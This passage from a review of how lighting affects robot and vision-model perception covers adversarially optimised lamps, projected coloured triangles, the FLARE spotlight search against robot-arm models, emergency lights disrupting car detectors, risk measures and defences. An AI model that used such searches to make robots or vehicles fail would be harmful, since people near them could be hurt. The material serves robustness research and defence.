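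Random relighting caused about half of OpenCLIP's loss, 26 of 51 percentage points. The search for optimised lamps can test up to 4,000 relit versions of each photograph, which gives it a large advantage over random relighting. Some errors may not be due to light, because a generative model can alter other details when it redraws a picture. Another AI model, GPT-4o, rated how natural the pictures looked on a four-point scale. In the OpenCLIP test, the score fell from 3.65 for the originals to 2.56 after random relighting and 2.11 after optimisation.

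The altered photographs also misled models that answer questions about pictures. LLaVA-1.6 answered 64% of questions correctly with the originals, 50% with random relighting, 43% with optimised relighting and 26% with the coloured triangle. Liu and colleagues report no test with real lamps.

The digital triangle is laid over the picture as a half-transparent colour, which isn't quite how light behaves. If the program blends colours in the usual way, pure blue over a white wall halves the wall's red and green values, whereas a real blue lamp adds blue light without removing red or green. A beam may therefore be unable to reproduce some of the most harmful triangles in the search.

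Zhao and colleagues also shone coloured triangles on real objects and filmed them for five to seven seconds with a phone on a tripod. Some models described a bowl on a shelf as a coffee table with a built-in sink, or mistook a backpack for a vase. These are selected examples, so they show that such errors can happen but not how often.

In the digital test, OpenAI CLIP was the most vulnerable model and EVA-CLIP the least, but with real light EVA-CLIP was among the more vulnerable and OpenAI CLIP among the less vulnerable. A digital test may therefore fail to predict which model is least vulnerable in practice. The team designed each triangle for a stationary camera, so the experiment doesn't show whether the error would persist if the camera moved, or whether it would divert a robot.

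### Emergency lights that disrupt detection without an attacker

Flashing lights on police cars and ambulances can cause similar errors, although nobody designed them to mislead a camera. Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) studied these lights in *PaniCar* because of 16 documented crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot hit parked emergency vehicles. They used the cameras of seven driver-assistance systems, including that of a 2023 Tesla Model 3, to film cars fitted with flashing lights, and ran the video through four publicly available object detectors. The lights and cameras were real, but the detectors weren't the cars' own software and didn't control any vehicle.

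In the Tesla recording, the detectors' confidence that the picture contained a car stayed above 0.9 while the lights were off. With the lights on, it fluctuated, and for three detectors it dipped below 0.4. For SSD, one of the three, confidence was 0.98 in a frame with the lights off and 0.03 in a frame with them on.

A further test gives good evidence that the flashing caused the fluctuations. A light sensor showed that one set of lights flashed about 1.3 times a second. The confidence of all four detectors rose and fell at the same rate when the lights were on, but not when they were off.

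The size of the effect depended on the lights and the surroundings. With a set of blue lights, the detector Faster R-CNN still found the car in 90% of frames at a strict confidence threshold of 0.9. With a set of red and blue lights, the detector's confidence was below 0.4 in 20% of frames. In another test, a phone filmed a car from five metres away as daylight faded. With the lights flashing, Faster R-CNN's lowest confidence was 0.95 in bright daylight and 0.59 in darkness. Even 0.59 would count as a detection at a threshold of 0.5, so darkness and flashing lights together don't always hide a car.

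The team tried three trackers, which link detections from one frame to the next, but none of them bridged the short gaps. The effect of the gaps on braking depends on their timing. Suppose a camera takes 24 pictures a second, the lights flash 1.3 times a second, the detector misses the car in 20% of frames, and the braking software needs ten detections in a row. If all the misses in a flash come together, the software gets about 15 detections in a row and can brake. If the misses are scattered at random, any given run of ten frames has only an 11% chance of having no misses.

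Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that Tesla's own detector may behave differently and note that driver distraction has been identified as a primary cause of the crashes. Their study therefore offers only a possible contributing cause. NHTSA told the team that it knew of some driver-assistance systems that "have not responded appropriately" to flashing emergency lights, which supports the claim that the problem occurs on roads but not that this mechanism causes it. Tesla replied that "adversarial modifications to the environment" fall outside its programme for reporting security flaws, although emergency lights are an ordinary part of traffic.

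## What separates a bad condition from an attack

A room may be dark by accident or because someone darkened it to sabotage a robot. It helps to measure how likely the robot is to fail in the dark before asking about the cause.

### Three measures of failure

Let c be a condition, such as a lamp setting or a density of fog, and F(c) the probability that the robot fails under it. Average risk is the expected failure rate over conditions as they occur:

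R_average = Σ P(c) · F(c)

where P(c) is the share of trips that take place under condition c. Worst-condition risk is the highest failure rate over a set C of plausible conditions, including rare ones:

R_condition = max F(c), for c in C

Crafted-attack risk is the highest failure rate over a set A, which contains the patterns, objects and signals that a particular attacker can make:

R_crafted = max F(a), for a in A

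If the set of conditions C includes every condition that occurs, the average risk can't exceed the risk under the worst condition in C. The risk from a crafted attack can be higher or lower than that worst-condition risk. It can be lower because an attacker may be unable to create the worst condition, as when the worst condition is fog and the attacker only has a printed poster.

The gap between these measures can be large. Take an invented household robot and five lamp settings.

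| Lamp setting | Share of trips | Failure rate | Contribution to average risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling lamp, normal | 70% | 4% | 2.80% |
| Ceiling lamp, full power | 15% | 5% | 0.75% |
| Ceiling lamp, dimmed | 10% | 8% | 0.80% |
| Warm table lamp | 4% | 10% | 0.40% |
| Desk lamp shining at the camera | 1% | 90% | 0.90% |

The average risk is 5.65%, and the worst-condition risk is 90%. If someone could project a pattern that stops the robot in 97% of trips, the crafted-attack risk would be at least 97%. The desk lamp matters even without an attacker, because it accounts for 16% of all failures but shines at the camera in only 1% of trips.

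The lighting search by Li and colleagues chooses a setting separately for each episode, rather than one setting for all of them. Suppose half of a robot's routes fail only in dim light and the other half only in bright light. Either setting alone makes half the routes fail, but a search that picks the worse setting for each route makes all of them fail. An attack success rate of 60% therefore doesn't mean that any single lamp setting stops the robot 60% of the time.

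Estimating P(c) and choosing C are hard in practice. *Causality-Driven Audits of Model Robustness* (2024) points out that the standard corruption tests apply each corruption independently, whereas real conditions such as darkness and motion blur often occur together. An average over separate corruptions can therefore be far from the average risk in a real building. To choose C, some researchers train a second network to generate realistic variations of an image. In *From Snow to Rain*, Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2026) used such a network to search for the snow and rain that most disrupted a traffic-sign classifier. The result approximates a worst-condition risk, but only for weather that the network has learned to generate.

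### Criteria for calling a condition an attack

Discussions of attacks often merge seven criteria. The table applies them to five cases in which a robot or car might fail.

| | Resident turns off a lamp | Thief turns off the same lamp | Tester searches for the worst setting | Attacker waits for sunset | Flashing ambulance passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent to make the robot fail | No | Yes | Only during the test | Yes | No |
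| Search for a failure | No | No | Yes | Only for a suitable time | No |
| Knowledge of the model | None | None needed | Its observed behaviour | That it does badly at dusk | None |
| Control of the surroundings | The lamp | The lamp | All the lamps | None | The ambulance's own lights |
| Adjustable parameters | One | One | One, or one per step | One, the time | None |
| Visible to people | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
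| Likely without an attacker | Yes | Yes | Depends on the setting | Yes, every day | Yes |

Whether the resident or the thief turns off the lamp, the camera records the same image and the robot is equally likely to fail. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes such cases by intent. It adopts an earlier definition of adversarial examples as inputs "that an attacker has intentionally designed to cause the model to make a mistake". By that definition, the thief is attacking the robot because the thief darkens the room to make it fail, which the resident doesn't intend. A thief who turns off the lamp only to hide from the neighbours isn't attacking the robot, even if it then drives into a table.

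The tester produces an adversarially chosen condition, an ordinary condition selected because it makes a particular system fail. Nobody has attacked the system, but searching for failures in this way can make them harder to predict. Gilmer and colleagues observe that an attacker whose method doesn't depend on the model produces a fixed distribution of inputs, which the defender can collect and study. A thief who always turns off the lamp is predictable in this way, but a search that reacts to the robot's behaviour may find a different setting after each software update.

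An attacker can exploit a bad condition without controlling the surroundings, for example by waiting for sunset. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the adversary changes nothing and hopes that an ordinary input will cause an error. Choosing when to act is more effective. In the lamp example, the robot fails 90% of the time when the desk lamp shines at the camera, so an attacker who can't touch any lamp can still get that failure rate by acting only at those times.

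An ambulance's flashing lights are a bad condition, however strongly they disturb a detector, but similar lights would be an attack if someone fitted them to a parked car to make other cars hit it.

Knowledge of the model and the number of adjustable parameters affect how difficult an attack is, but not whether something counts as an attack. A thief can flip a switch without knowing anything about the model. Gilmer and colleagues likewise point out that knocking over a stop sign takes no expertise and is more reliable than designing a subtle sticker. Stop signs also blow over in the wind, so a car has to cope with a missing sign whether or not anyone removed it.

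Whether people can notice a change is also a poor test of whether it is an attack. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service where attackers would need to make a change that people couldn't notice at all, and found no compelling example. Being hard to notice can help an attacker avoid blame or continue for longer, but a dark room gives a thief much the same advantage, because people who notice the darkness have no reason to suspect an attack.

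### The Exeter survey's definition

In their University of Exeter survey, Wang and colleagues define an attack by what it does to the image. An adversary adds a perturbation δ to the original observation V:

V′ = V + δ

They add that people usually can't detect the disturbance, which makes the robot choose a different command. This description fits the faint changes to image files that early research studied, but it doesn't fit a dark room well.

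The equation alone doesn't rule out any change to an image, because the difference between any two images can serve as δ. The requirement that people not notice the change does rule some out, such as a lamp going out. That might lower a pixel's value by 160 levels, from 180 to 20, whereas researchers studying unnoticeable attacks often allow a change of about 8.

The equation for δ also allows image changes that a lamp can't produce. A colour image of 640 by 480 pixels has 921,600 values, and an attacker who edits the file can change each one separately. A lamp has a single brightness, and changing it changes all the values together, in proportions set by the room's surfaces.

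A further difficulty arises in a closed loop. If the dark image makes the robot turn left instead of right, the robot takes its next picture from a different place, and there is no original observation from that place to which anyone added a perturbation. Li and colleagues' equations avoid this problem because they treat the light as an input to image formation. However, their summary of earlier research describes adversarial attacks as imperceptible to people, and people can see the lamp they use.

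Another weak point in the survey's classification is that Wang and colleagues list electromagnetic signal injection under "Adversarial Light" and cite a study of it as an example of changed lighting conditions. In such an attack, a transmitter interferes with the camera's electronics from a distance. In *Anti-ESIA*, Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied its effects as lost pixels and strips of false colour. *Understanding Impacts of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Object Detection* (2024) reports that it can also disrupt object detectors.

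The grouping may reflect the fact that light is also electromagnetic radiation, but the two attacks enter the camera in different ways. Injection doesn't change the light in the room, so neither a person there nor a light meter would detect it. Changing the lighting doesn't help, but metal shielding around the camera's wiring might. A separate category for interference with the sensor's electronics would be clearer and would keep failures under injected signals from counting as evidence of how cameras perform in dark rooms.

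### Is ordinary lighting a more relevant test?

Li and colleagues argue that lighting attacks have more practical relevance than adversarial textures because lighting is part of everyday life. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A failure in a test matters in practice only if robots are likely to meet the condition that caused it.
2. Robots in homes hardly ever meet optimised textures or patches.
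3. Robots in homes often meet different light levels, and lamps that someone switches on or off.
4. Lighting chosen by a search makes robots fail.
5. Failures under lighting attacks therefore matter more than failures under texture attacks.

Judging a condition by how likely it is makes sense for accidents but not for deliberate attacks. An attacker who wants to stop a robot will use any condition that works, however rare it is in other homes. Lighting may still be the more serious threat, but only because it's easier to change.

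There is also a gap between the premises about lighting, because the search produces a sequence of lamp settings, and that sequence may be extraordinary even if each setting is common. A lamp that is either on or off at each of 40 steps has 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible sequences. Residents produce very few of these, usually switching the lamp once or not at all.

Finding a failure by search shows that chance could produce it, but not how often. A thorough enough search would report a failure whether the robot fails under only one of the 1.1 trillion sequences or under half of them. If the lamp switched at random, the robot would fail about once in a trillion trips in the first case and on about half of its trips in the second.

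SPOC often fails when the light is switched on and off at random, so harmful sequences are common among those with frequent switching. These failures therefore support the reply better than the optimised sequence does. Such flickering is rare in homes, though a faulty lamp or a child playing with the switch could cause it.

A single switch is closer to normal life than unlimited switching. It hardly affected SPOC's object navigation, but it raised the attack success rate on FLaRe's Fetch task from 69% to 84%, more than half of the gain from unlimited switching. The program chose when to switch, and some of the extra failures may be due to chance, so a resident who switched once would probably cause fewer.

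Lighting tests can be more relevant to accidents than patch tests, as long as they include randomly chosen lighting conditions at realistic rates. The success rate of a search optimised to find failures doesn't show that a lighting test is relevant to accidents.

### Do the two kinds of robustness go together?

The distinction would matter less to engineers if models that resist crafted attacks also coped well with bad light. Researchers disagree about whether they do. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argue that the two problems are closely related. They define corruption robustness as the probability that a model correctly classifies a randomly corrupted image, and adversarial robustness as the probability that no misclassified image lies within a small distance ε of a clean image.

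Their argument is geometric. An image with n values is a point in n-dimensional space, and random noise of size σ in each value moves it a typical distance of σ√n. If a flat boundary separates right answers from wrong ones, and the model is wrong for a share μ of the noisy images, the nearest error lies at a distance of

d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, d is 0.23. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so the noise typically moves it by 5.54. The nearest error is about 24 times closer than a typical noisy image. Ford and colleagues found that several neural networks roughly followed this pattern, although their boundaries aren't flat.

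The formula also shows why the number of adjustable parameters matters. With one value instead of 3,072, noise typically moves the image by 0.1, and the nearest error, at 0.23, is more than twice as far away. So when random noise causes even rare failures, a tiny change is enough for an attacker who controls thousands of pixels to cause an error, but not necessarily for one who controls only the brightness of a single lamp.

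Ford and colleagues found a serious exception to the link in their own tests. Adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training data, made a classifier more robust to noise and blur. But the classifier did worse than an ordinary one in simulated fog and on images with a severe loss of contrast, where its accuracy was 55.3%, compared with 85.7% for the ordinary classifier.

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019) found a similar split in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*. They trained one classifier normally and four with different attacks. The scores below are accuracy on altered images divided by accuracy on clean ones.

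| Change to the image | Normal training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.81 | 0.91 to 0.96 |
| Blur | 0.78 | 0.91 to 0.94 |
| Brightness | 0.94 | 0.86 to 0.88 |
| Contrast | 0.87 | 0.73 to 0.78 |
| Colour | 0.72 | 0.61 to 0.69 |
| Average of ten changes | 0.85 | 0.84 to 0.85 |

Training on the ten ordinary changes didn't protect against attacks either. Under one attack with full access to the model, the score was 0.02 with or without that training. Laugros and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of robustness are independent. This fits the average, in which adversarial training's gains for noise and blur cancel its losses for brightness, contrast and colour. Dim light can change all five at once, so these scores don't predict whether adversarial training would help or harm a robot in a dark room.

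Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, attribute the split to the scale of the changes. Noise mostly alters fine detail, whereas fog and contrast loss alter broad areas of the picture. Adversarial training teaches a model to ignore fine detail and rely on broad areas, which makes it more vulnerable when those areas change. Yin and colleagues also found that training on noise with the same mix of fine and broad variation as fog lowered accuracy in the heaviest fog from 74% to 46%, which shows that this explanation has limits.

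Later results are mixed. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) also finds that adversarially trained models cope worse with changes in contrast. *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (2024) reports that adversarial training lowered a driving model's average error by 0.15 across six corruptions, including contrast changes. Two of the six were kinds of noise, so the average doesn't show how much of the improvement came from contrast. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) finds that the reported harm does not always occur when the attacks used in training are weak.

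In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) found that 90% of adversarial errors disappeared when they allowed only realistic images. The remaining errors resembled cases that people also find difficult. The experiment used an artificial classification problem, but it suggests that many failures caused by crafted attacks are a poor guide to what a robot will do in ordinary bad light.

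### Risk estimates, testing and liability

A risk estimate needs the average risk, the risk under attack and the share of trips, q, on which an attacker is present:

R = (1 − q) · R_average + q · R_attack

If an attacker controls the lamps in the earlier example on 1% of trips, the total risk rises from 5.65% to about 6.5%. Suppose a second robot fails on 10% of ordinary trips but on 30% under the worst lamp setting. It is safer than the first only if attackers are present on more than 6.8% of trips. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a similar comparison of image classifiers, in which a defended model is preferable to an undefended one only if attackers are present at least 7.1% of the time. The share of trips with an attacker is probably much higher for a security robot than for a vacuum cleaner. Failure rates also understate the harm from attackers, who can time a failure to do the most damage.

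Average risk and worst-condition risk need different tests. To estimate average risk, engineers have to sample conditions in proportion to how often they occur, for example from a log of light levels in the building. To estimate worst-condition risk, they have to search for the worst condition, and the highest failure rate they confirm with repeat runs is only a lower bound on that risk. A search that finds no failure may have been too weak. According to Gilmer and colleagues, later researchers showed that 18 proposed defences against adversarial examples were less robust than their developers had reported.

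For liability, intent matters most when judging the person who caused the condition. A thief who darkens a room to make a robot hit someone is to blame in a way that a resident who turns off the lamp to go to bed isn't. The manufacturer may be equally liable in both cases, because in many countries its liability depends partly on whether the product was reasonably safe in foreseeable conditions. A dark living room is foreseeable whoever turned off the lamp, and so is an ambulance on a road. A patch optimised against one model is harder to foresee, at least until someone publishes it. Publishing the harmful settings found by a lighting search could likewise make it harder for a manufacturer to argue that it couldn't have known about them.

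After an accident, the robot's camera images can show that the room was dark but usually not why. An investigator would also need records of when the lamps were switched on and off, and the robot's log of when it detected the poor view and how it responded.

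## How the failures can be reduced

The protection has to match the fault. A distribution shift calls for more training, while an information loss calls for a better exposure, more light or another sensor. Training a second model on the bad images, as in the FogDrive test, helps to distinguish the two faults. If that model also fails, the detail is probably missing from the images. When no protection is enough, the robot has to slow down, stop or stay out of those conditions.

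### Training on corrupted images

*NavTrust* compared several kinds of training on ETPNav, the agent with depth sensing that still reached its goal in the laboratory when its images were darkened. Data augmentation mixes corrupted images with clean ones. The corruption can change with every image or stay the same for a whole episode. In distillation, a "teacher" model already trained this way guides a "student", which learns to choose the same movements from corrupted images. Adapters are small extra layers that learn to correct the image features while the rest of the model stays fixed.

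The table shows what share of its normal success rate the agent kept, averaged over eight corruptions of the colour images and four of the depth readings.

| Training | Corrupted colour | Corrupted depth |
|---|---|---|
| New corruption for each image | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| One corruption per episode | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| One per episode, stronger corruptions | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Teacher and student | 0.93 | 0.85 |
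| Adapters | 0.33 | 0.89 |

Without any of this training, the depth score was 0.62, so every method helped with depth on average, though training sometimes made results worse for individual faults. After training with one corruption per episode, the agent succeeded in 59% of episodes with noisy depth but only 25% with missing depth readings. Training with a new corruption for each image led to success in 33% of episodes with noisy depth and 51% with missing readings.

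Adapters were the best method for depth sensors but by far the worst for colour sensors, where the success rate fell to between 14% and 30%. *NavTrust* attributes the drop to a poor match between the adapters and the colour encoder.

The high colour scores overstate the benefit of training, because the untreated agent already handled several colour corruptions fairly well. Training and testing used the same types of corruption, so the scores don't show how the agent would handle an unfamiliar type. They also don't show whether training made the agent worse on clean images, because they all appear to be measured against the untreated agent's normal success rate of 65%.

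On the physical robot, augmentation shortened the route from 50 steps to 42 when images were dark and noisy, and from 52 to 46 when frames were randomly blacked out. The route took 25 steps with clean images, so augmentation removed only about a third of the extra steps in the first case and less than a quarter in the second.

A stronger image encoder can help without special training for darkness, as SigLIP2 did in the room test from *LCLA*. SigLIP2 was also better in normal light, so much of its advantage in the dark came from being a better model overall.

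### A robot arm that learned to ignore colour

In July 2026, Watanabe and colleagues, studying robot arms that follow written commands, found that training on varied light can have a side effect that ordinary tests miss. Their attack program, FLARE, adjusts a spotlight's hue, saturation, brightness value, intensity, height and beam angle to search for a setting that makes an arm fail. It needs no access to the model's internals.

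FLARE tries 300 settings in a simulator, the first 50 of them at random. It scores each one by

L = average deviation + 2 · final deviation + 5 · failure

where the deviations are distances between the gripper's positions in normal and altered light, and failure is 1 or 0. The chosen light then stays the same for every episode. This largely avoids the repeated-tries problem in the room-lighting attack on SPOC, because one setting has to work across 500 episodes instead of getting many chances at each.

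The researchers also trained a second version of the SmolVLA model with random changes in hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and sharpness. The table gives success rates in per cent on three sets of simulated tasks.

| Model and images | Spatial | Object | LIBERO-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, normal light | 81.2 | 89.4 | 58.4 |
| Original, random spotlights | 15.4 | 7.8 | 22.4 |
| Original, optimised spotlight | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
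| Original, greyscale images | 0.0 | 10.0 | 0.0 |
| Augmented, normal light | 79.4 | 89.8 | 50.2 |
| Augmented, optimised spotlight | 78.8 | 93.2 | 47.2 |
| Augmented, greyscale images | 80.1 | 90.5 | 47.8 |

Random spotlights caused most of the drop in success, so the original model was vulnerable to almost any unfamiliar spotlight. The success rate of another model, OpenVLA, fell to between 1.6% and 11.2% under optimised light. On a physical arm that had to put a red ball in a black bin, a real spotlight cut SmolVLA's successes from 27 out of 40 trials to none, and those of a third model, π0.5, from 31 to 10.

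Augmentation only seemed to solve the problem, because it taught the model to ignore colour. The training rotated hues by up to 180 degrees, which can turn a red ball green or blue while the correct movement stays the same. When the team removed the colour from the images, the original model failed almost completely, while the augmented one worked as well as before.

The augmented version of SmolVLA did worse than the original in normal light when a command depended on colour. Researchers placed a red and a blue ball in front of the arm and told it which one to pick up. The original succeeded in 79% of 80 trials and the augmented version in 49%. The published percentages for the augmented version correspond to 39 successes and 37 grasps of the wrong ball, so it chose between the colours at about chance level.

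The researchers' remedy, ChromaGuard, leaves hue unchanged but keeps the other random augmentations. With it, SmolVLA succeeded in 95% of trials in normal light and 89% under the spotlight. It helped π0.5 much less, which succeeded in 51% and 55% of trials under the same two conditions. Even without augmentation, π0.5 had picked the wrong ball almost as often as the right one, so it had little ability to distinguish colours for ChromaGuard to preserve.

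These experiments concern manipulation, and the drop to zero doesn't carry over to navigation. An arm stays under the same lamp and its cameras cover a small workspace, but a robot crossing a building soon moves out of the spotlight's beam. The warning about training is more likely to carry over, since a navigating robot may also need colour to stop at a red door or find a green bin. Testing on greyscale images is a simple way to check, for example, whether the random colour changes in *LCLA*'s training had the same side effect.

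### Repairing images or models during use

Software can try to clean each image before the navigation model receives it, instead of retraining the model. In *FlowDec*, Zhang and Chen (2026) trained a generative network to do this for NaVid, the colour-only agent that did badly in simulated dim light. The network starts with a compressed version of the corrupted image mixed with random noise (5% image, 95% noise) and turns this mixture into a clean image, using the corrupted image as a guide.

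FlowDec then checks whether the picture has changed plausibly since the previous one. It has learned from 2.4 million pairs of clean images how a view typically changes when the robot moves forward or turns. If the change is too unusual for the last movement, FlowDec makes a second version of the picture that also uses the previous image, and blends the two versions if the second fits better.

On one set of routes, six severe corruptions lowered NaVid's average success rate from 41% to about 22%. FlowDec raised it to 27%, recovering just over a quarter of the loss. On a second set, it recovered about a fifth. The six corruptions included fog and snow but not darkness, so these results provide little evidence about performance in dark rooms. On clean images, FlowDec lowered the success rate by half a percentage point, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. It also increased the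 time per step from 370 to 543 milliseconds.

Cleaning up images can also make navigation worse. SCUNet, a general noise remover, lowered NaVid's success rate from 28% to 19% on heavily compressed images and from 21% to zero on low-contrast ones. Other generative methods produced images that were convincing individually, but the same wall looked different from one frame to the next. This inconsistency can matter more than some remaining noise for a robot that judges its progress from a series of images.

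Zhang and Chen also tried FlowDec on a four-legged robot. Across four tasks, successes rose from 14 to 25 out of 80 trials, a difference of about two standard errors. Half of the trials used artificial noise. The other half took place outdoors, with real changes in light and motion blur. There, successes rose from 9 to 14 out of 40, which could easily be chance.

Another approach lets the navigation model keep learning while it works. Without a person to tell it the right movement, it needs some other signal. A common choice is to reduce the entropy of its output,

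H = −Σ p · ln p

where p is the probability of each possible movement. Low entropy means that the model strongly prefers one movement. Suppose that in a dim corridor the model gives a wrong left turn 60% and the correct right turn 40%, an entropy of 0.67. Training might move these to 90% and 10%, which cuts the entropy to 0.33 and makes the robot more certain of its mistake. *Asking Less, Adapting Better* (2026) looks for a more reliable signal by asking people for feedback, but only on selected routes and steps. That works only where somebody is available to answer.

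### Why brightening can't restore a dark image

Suppose a dark stair edge produces 8 electrons per pixel and the floor beside it 12, and the camera records one brightness level for every full 20 electrons. It records both surfaces as zero. Multiplying the pixel values by 50 still gives zero for both, so software cannot recover the edge from those pixels.

A camera that counted every electron would do only slightly better. The surfaces differ by 4 electrons, while their combined shot noise is √(8 + 12), or about 4.5. Averaging 25 neighbouring pixels would cut the noise to 0.9 and reveal the difference, but the picture would be five times coarser in each direction, and a stair edge only two pixels wide would disappear in the average.

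Increasing the exposure tenfold would give 80 and 120 electrons on the two sides of the edge. The difference would be 40 electrons and the noise 14, so the edge would be visible at full resolution. The exposure has to change before the camera takes the picture, because brightening the image afterwards can repair only a distribution shift.

### Exposure and added light

Auto-exposure methods designed for robots don't necessarily do better than ordinary ones. *Reproducible Evaluation of Camera Auto-Exposure Methods in the Field* (Gamache, Fortin and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods on 59 trips covering 13.4 kilometres. A backpack of cameras took six pictures in quick succession, with exposures from 1 to 32 milliseconds, and software used them to calculate the picture each method would have taken. The classical method, which aims for a medium average brightness, did best overall.

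The dynamic range of the scene at a tunnel exit can exceed 120 decibels, while a single exposure from a 12-bit camera covers at most 72. Taking several pictures with different exposures, called bracketing, can cover more of the range. Two exposures that differ by a factor of 250 would add the missing 48 decibels.

Gamache, Lavertu and colleagues tested an adaptive version of exposure bracketing in *Bracketing Shows the Way* (2026), at a tunnel exit where the light jumped from 30 to 80,000 lux. Their program chooses a short exposure that leaves about 1% of the pixels close to white and a long one that leaves about 1% close to black. A third lies halfway between them on a logarithmic scale, so exposures of 0.1 and 1.6 milliseconds would give a middle one of 0.4 milliseconds. The camera cycles through short, middle, long and middle again, and the position-tracking software matches pictures with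 similar exposures.

The team drove a small remote-controlled car through the exit five times with each method. All runs used the same tracking software. The table shows the typical position error over 5-metre stretches.

| Pictures | Error |
|---|---|
| Ordinary automatic exposure | 4.97 m |
| Three fixed exposures | 3.73 m |
| Adaptive exposures merged into one picture | 2.91 m |
| Adaptive exposures used separately | 1.10 m |

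The 78% improvement over automatic exposure is probably larger than a real car would get. To imitate a speed of 32 metres per second, the researchers slowed the camera to four pictures a second, and automatic exposure left the software almost nothing to match for about one second, or four pictures. A real car's camera, at 30 pictures a second, would take four pictures in only 0.13 seconds. The car could cover that gap with its motion sensors, which the researchers left out to isolate the effect of the images. At lower imitated speeds, the two methods performed about equally. The tracking software is also too slow to use during a drive.

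Very long exposures can help a robot recognize places in the dark. *Long Exposure Localization in Darkness Using Consumer Cameras* (2025) reports that a system could match places even when the exposure times of two pictures differed more than tenfold. But the blur made the pictures unsuitable for visual odometry, so a robot that uses long exposures has to measure its motion another way, for example with its wheels.

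Adding light avoids the choice between noise and blur, at the cost of power and reflections. Turkar, Kim and Dantu (2025), in *Active Illumination Control in Low-Light Environments using NightHawk*, put a 50-watt lamp on a four-legged robot and steered it through a dark culvert 66 metres long and one metre wide. NightHawk adjusts the lamp and the exposure together, using a neural network's estimate of how useful the picture is for tracking:

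M = R · Q²

R is the average chance of finding the same points again, and Q is how reliably the software could match them. If R stays at 0.5 and Q falls from 0.6 to 0.3, M drops from 0.18 to 0.045. When M stays too low for several pictures in a row, the program searches for better settings.

With automatic exposure and no lamp, the software tracked a point for an average of 2.33 frames. This rose to 4.70 frames with the lamp always at full power and 6.94 with NightHawk. The reported improvement of 47 to 197% compares NightHawk with these two alternatives. NightHawk also used an exposure of about 8 milliseconds, compared with 15 without a lamp, which nearly halves motion blur. On entering the culvert, it set the lamp to only 54% of full power, a useful saving on a robot with 150 watts in total.

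Each search for new settings takes at least 20 seconds, and the robot may have to stand still during it. That is acceptable for inspecting a culvert but not for driving a car. The score M is an imperfect guide to tracking, because it was higher with the lamp at full power than with NightHawk's settings, even though tracking was worse at full power. A person steered the robot, so the test doesn't show how much better it would have navigated on its own.

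In a larger space, a robot's own lamp creates strong contrast. Its light weakens with the square of the distance, so it illuminates a wall 1 metre away 64 times as strongly as one 8 metres away. This may partly explain why such a lamp hardly helped NaVid in the simulator.

### Adding a different sensor

A second sensor can supply details that the camera image lacks, if it still works in the conditions that degrade the image. Depth sensing can help in the dark, and radar or a thermal camera can help in smoke. Event cameras can handle high contrast, but place recognition with them still works poorly at night.

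The benefit also depends on how the software uses the extra readings. ETPNav chooses its possible next positions from depth alone, which protects this step from dark images but exposes it to bad depth readings. WMNav decides mainly from colour images and uses depth to place things on a map. *NavTrust* argues that this makes WMNav less dependent on accurate depth. When the researchers rounded the depth readings coarsely, ETPNav fell from 65% to 48% and WMNav only from 55% to 51%, which supports this. With random depth noise, however, WMNav lost slightly more than ETPNav did on another set of routes, so the design explains only part of the difference.

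Engineers often justify a second sensor by multiplying failure rates. If a camera and a lidar each fail on 1% of trips, and the failures are independent, both fail on

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

or 0.01% of trips. Fog breaks the assumption of independence, because it can impair both at once. Suppose that 1% of trips are foggy, with these failure rates.

| | Share of trips | Each sensor fails | Both fail |
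|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 1% | 60% | 36% |
| No fog | 99% | 0.4% | 0.0016% |
| All trips | 100% | 1% | 0.36% |

Each sensor still fails on about 1% of all trips, but both now fail together on 36 trips in 10,000 instead of one. A radar that also failed on 1% of trips, but no more often in fog than in other conditions, would bring that number back to about one. The value of a second sensor therefore depends more on how often it fails when the camera fails than on how often it fails overall.

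### When sensors disagree

When two sensors disagree, the software needs a rule for choosing between them. Suppose each sensor misses 1% of obstacles and reports an obstacle in 1% of clear scenes, and their errors are independent.

| Rule for stopping | Missed obstacles | Needless stops |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor alone | 1% | 1% |
| Either of two reports an obstacle | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Both of two report it | 1.99% | 0.01% |
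| At least two of three report it | 0.03% | 0.03% |

A vehicle with two sensors can stop when either one detects an obstacle, or only when both do. The first rule reduces missed obstacles but nearly doubles needless stops, and the second does the reverse. Needless stops are dangerous on a motorway, where a car behind may not brake in time.

A majority vote among three sensors can be dangerous in fog. If the camera and the lidar both miss a stopped lorry and only the radar detects it, the two impaired sensors outvote the working one. A system that uses voting therefore still needs to detect which sensors the fog has impaired.

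### Protection against an adversary who adapts

A protection that works against ordinary bad light may fail against an attacker who studies it and adapts. The tests of FlowDec, NightHawk and exposure bracketing included no attacker. *NavTrust* leaves adaptive attackers to future work. Watanabe and colleagues say they haven't yet explored lights that change over time or attacks that respond to the robot's movements.

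In simulation, the optimised spotlight did about as little harm to the augmented model as random spotlights did. Augmentation may have removed the weakness, or the spotlight's settings may have worked only against the original model. Searching for new settings against each defended model, with an equal number of tries, would show which explanation is right.

Some defences against patches come with a mathematical guarantee. Wang and colleagues describe one for image recognition that restricts each feature in the network to a small area of the picture. Suppose 100 such features vote on what the picture shows and a patch can touch at most nine of them. If the correct answer leads by more than 18 votes, no pattern on the patch can reverse the result, even if the attacker knows how the defence works. The guarantee doesn't cover changes in lighting, because a lamp can change all 100 features at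 once.

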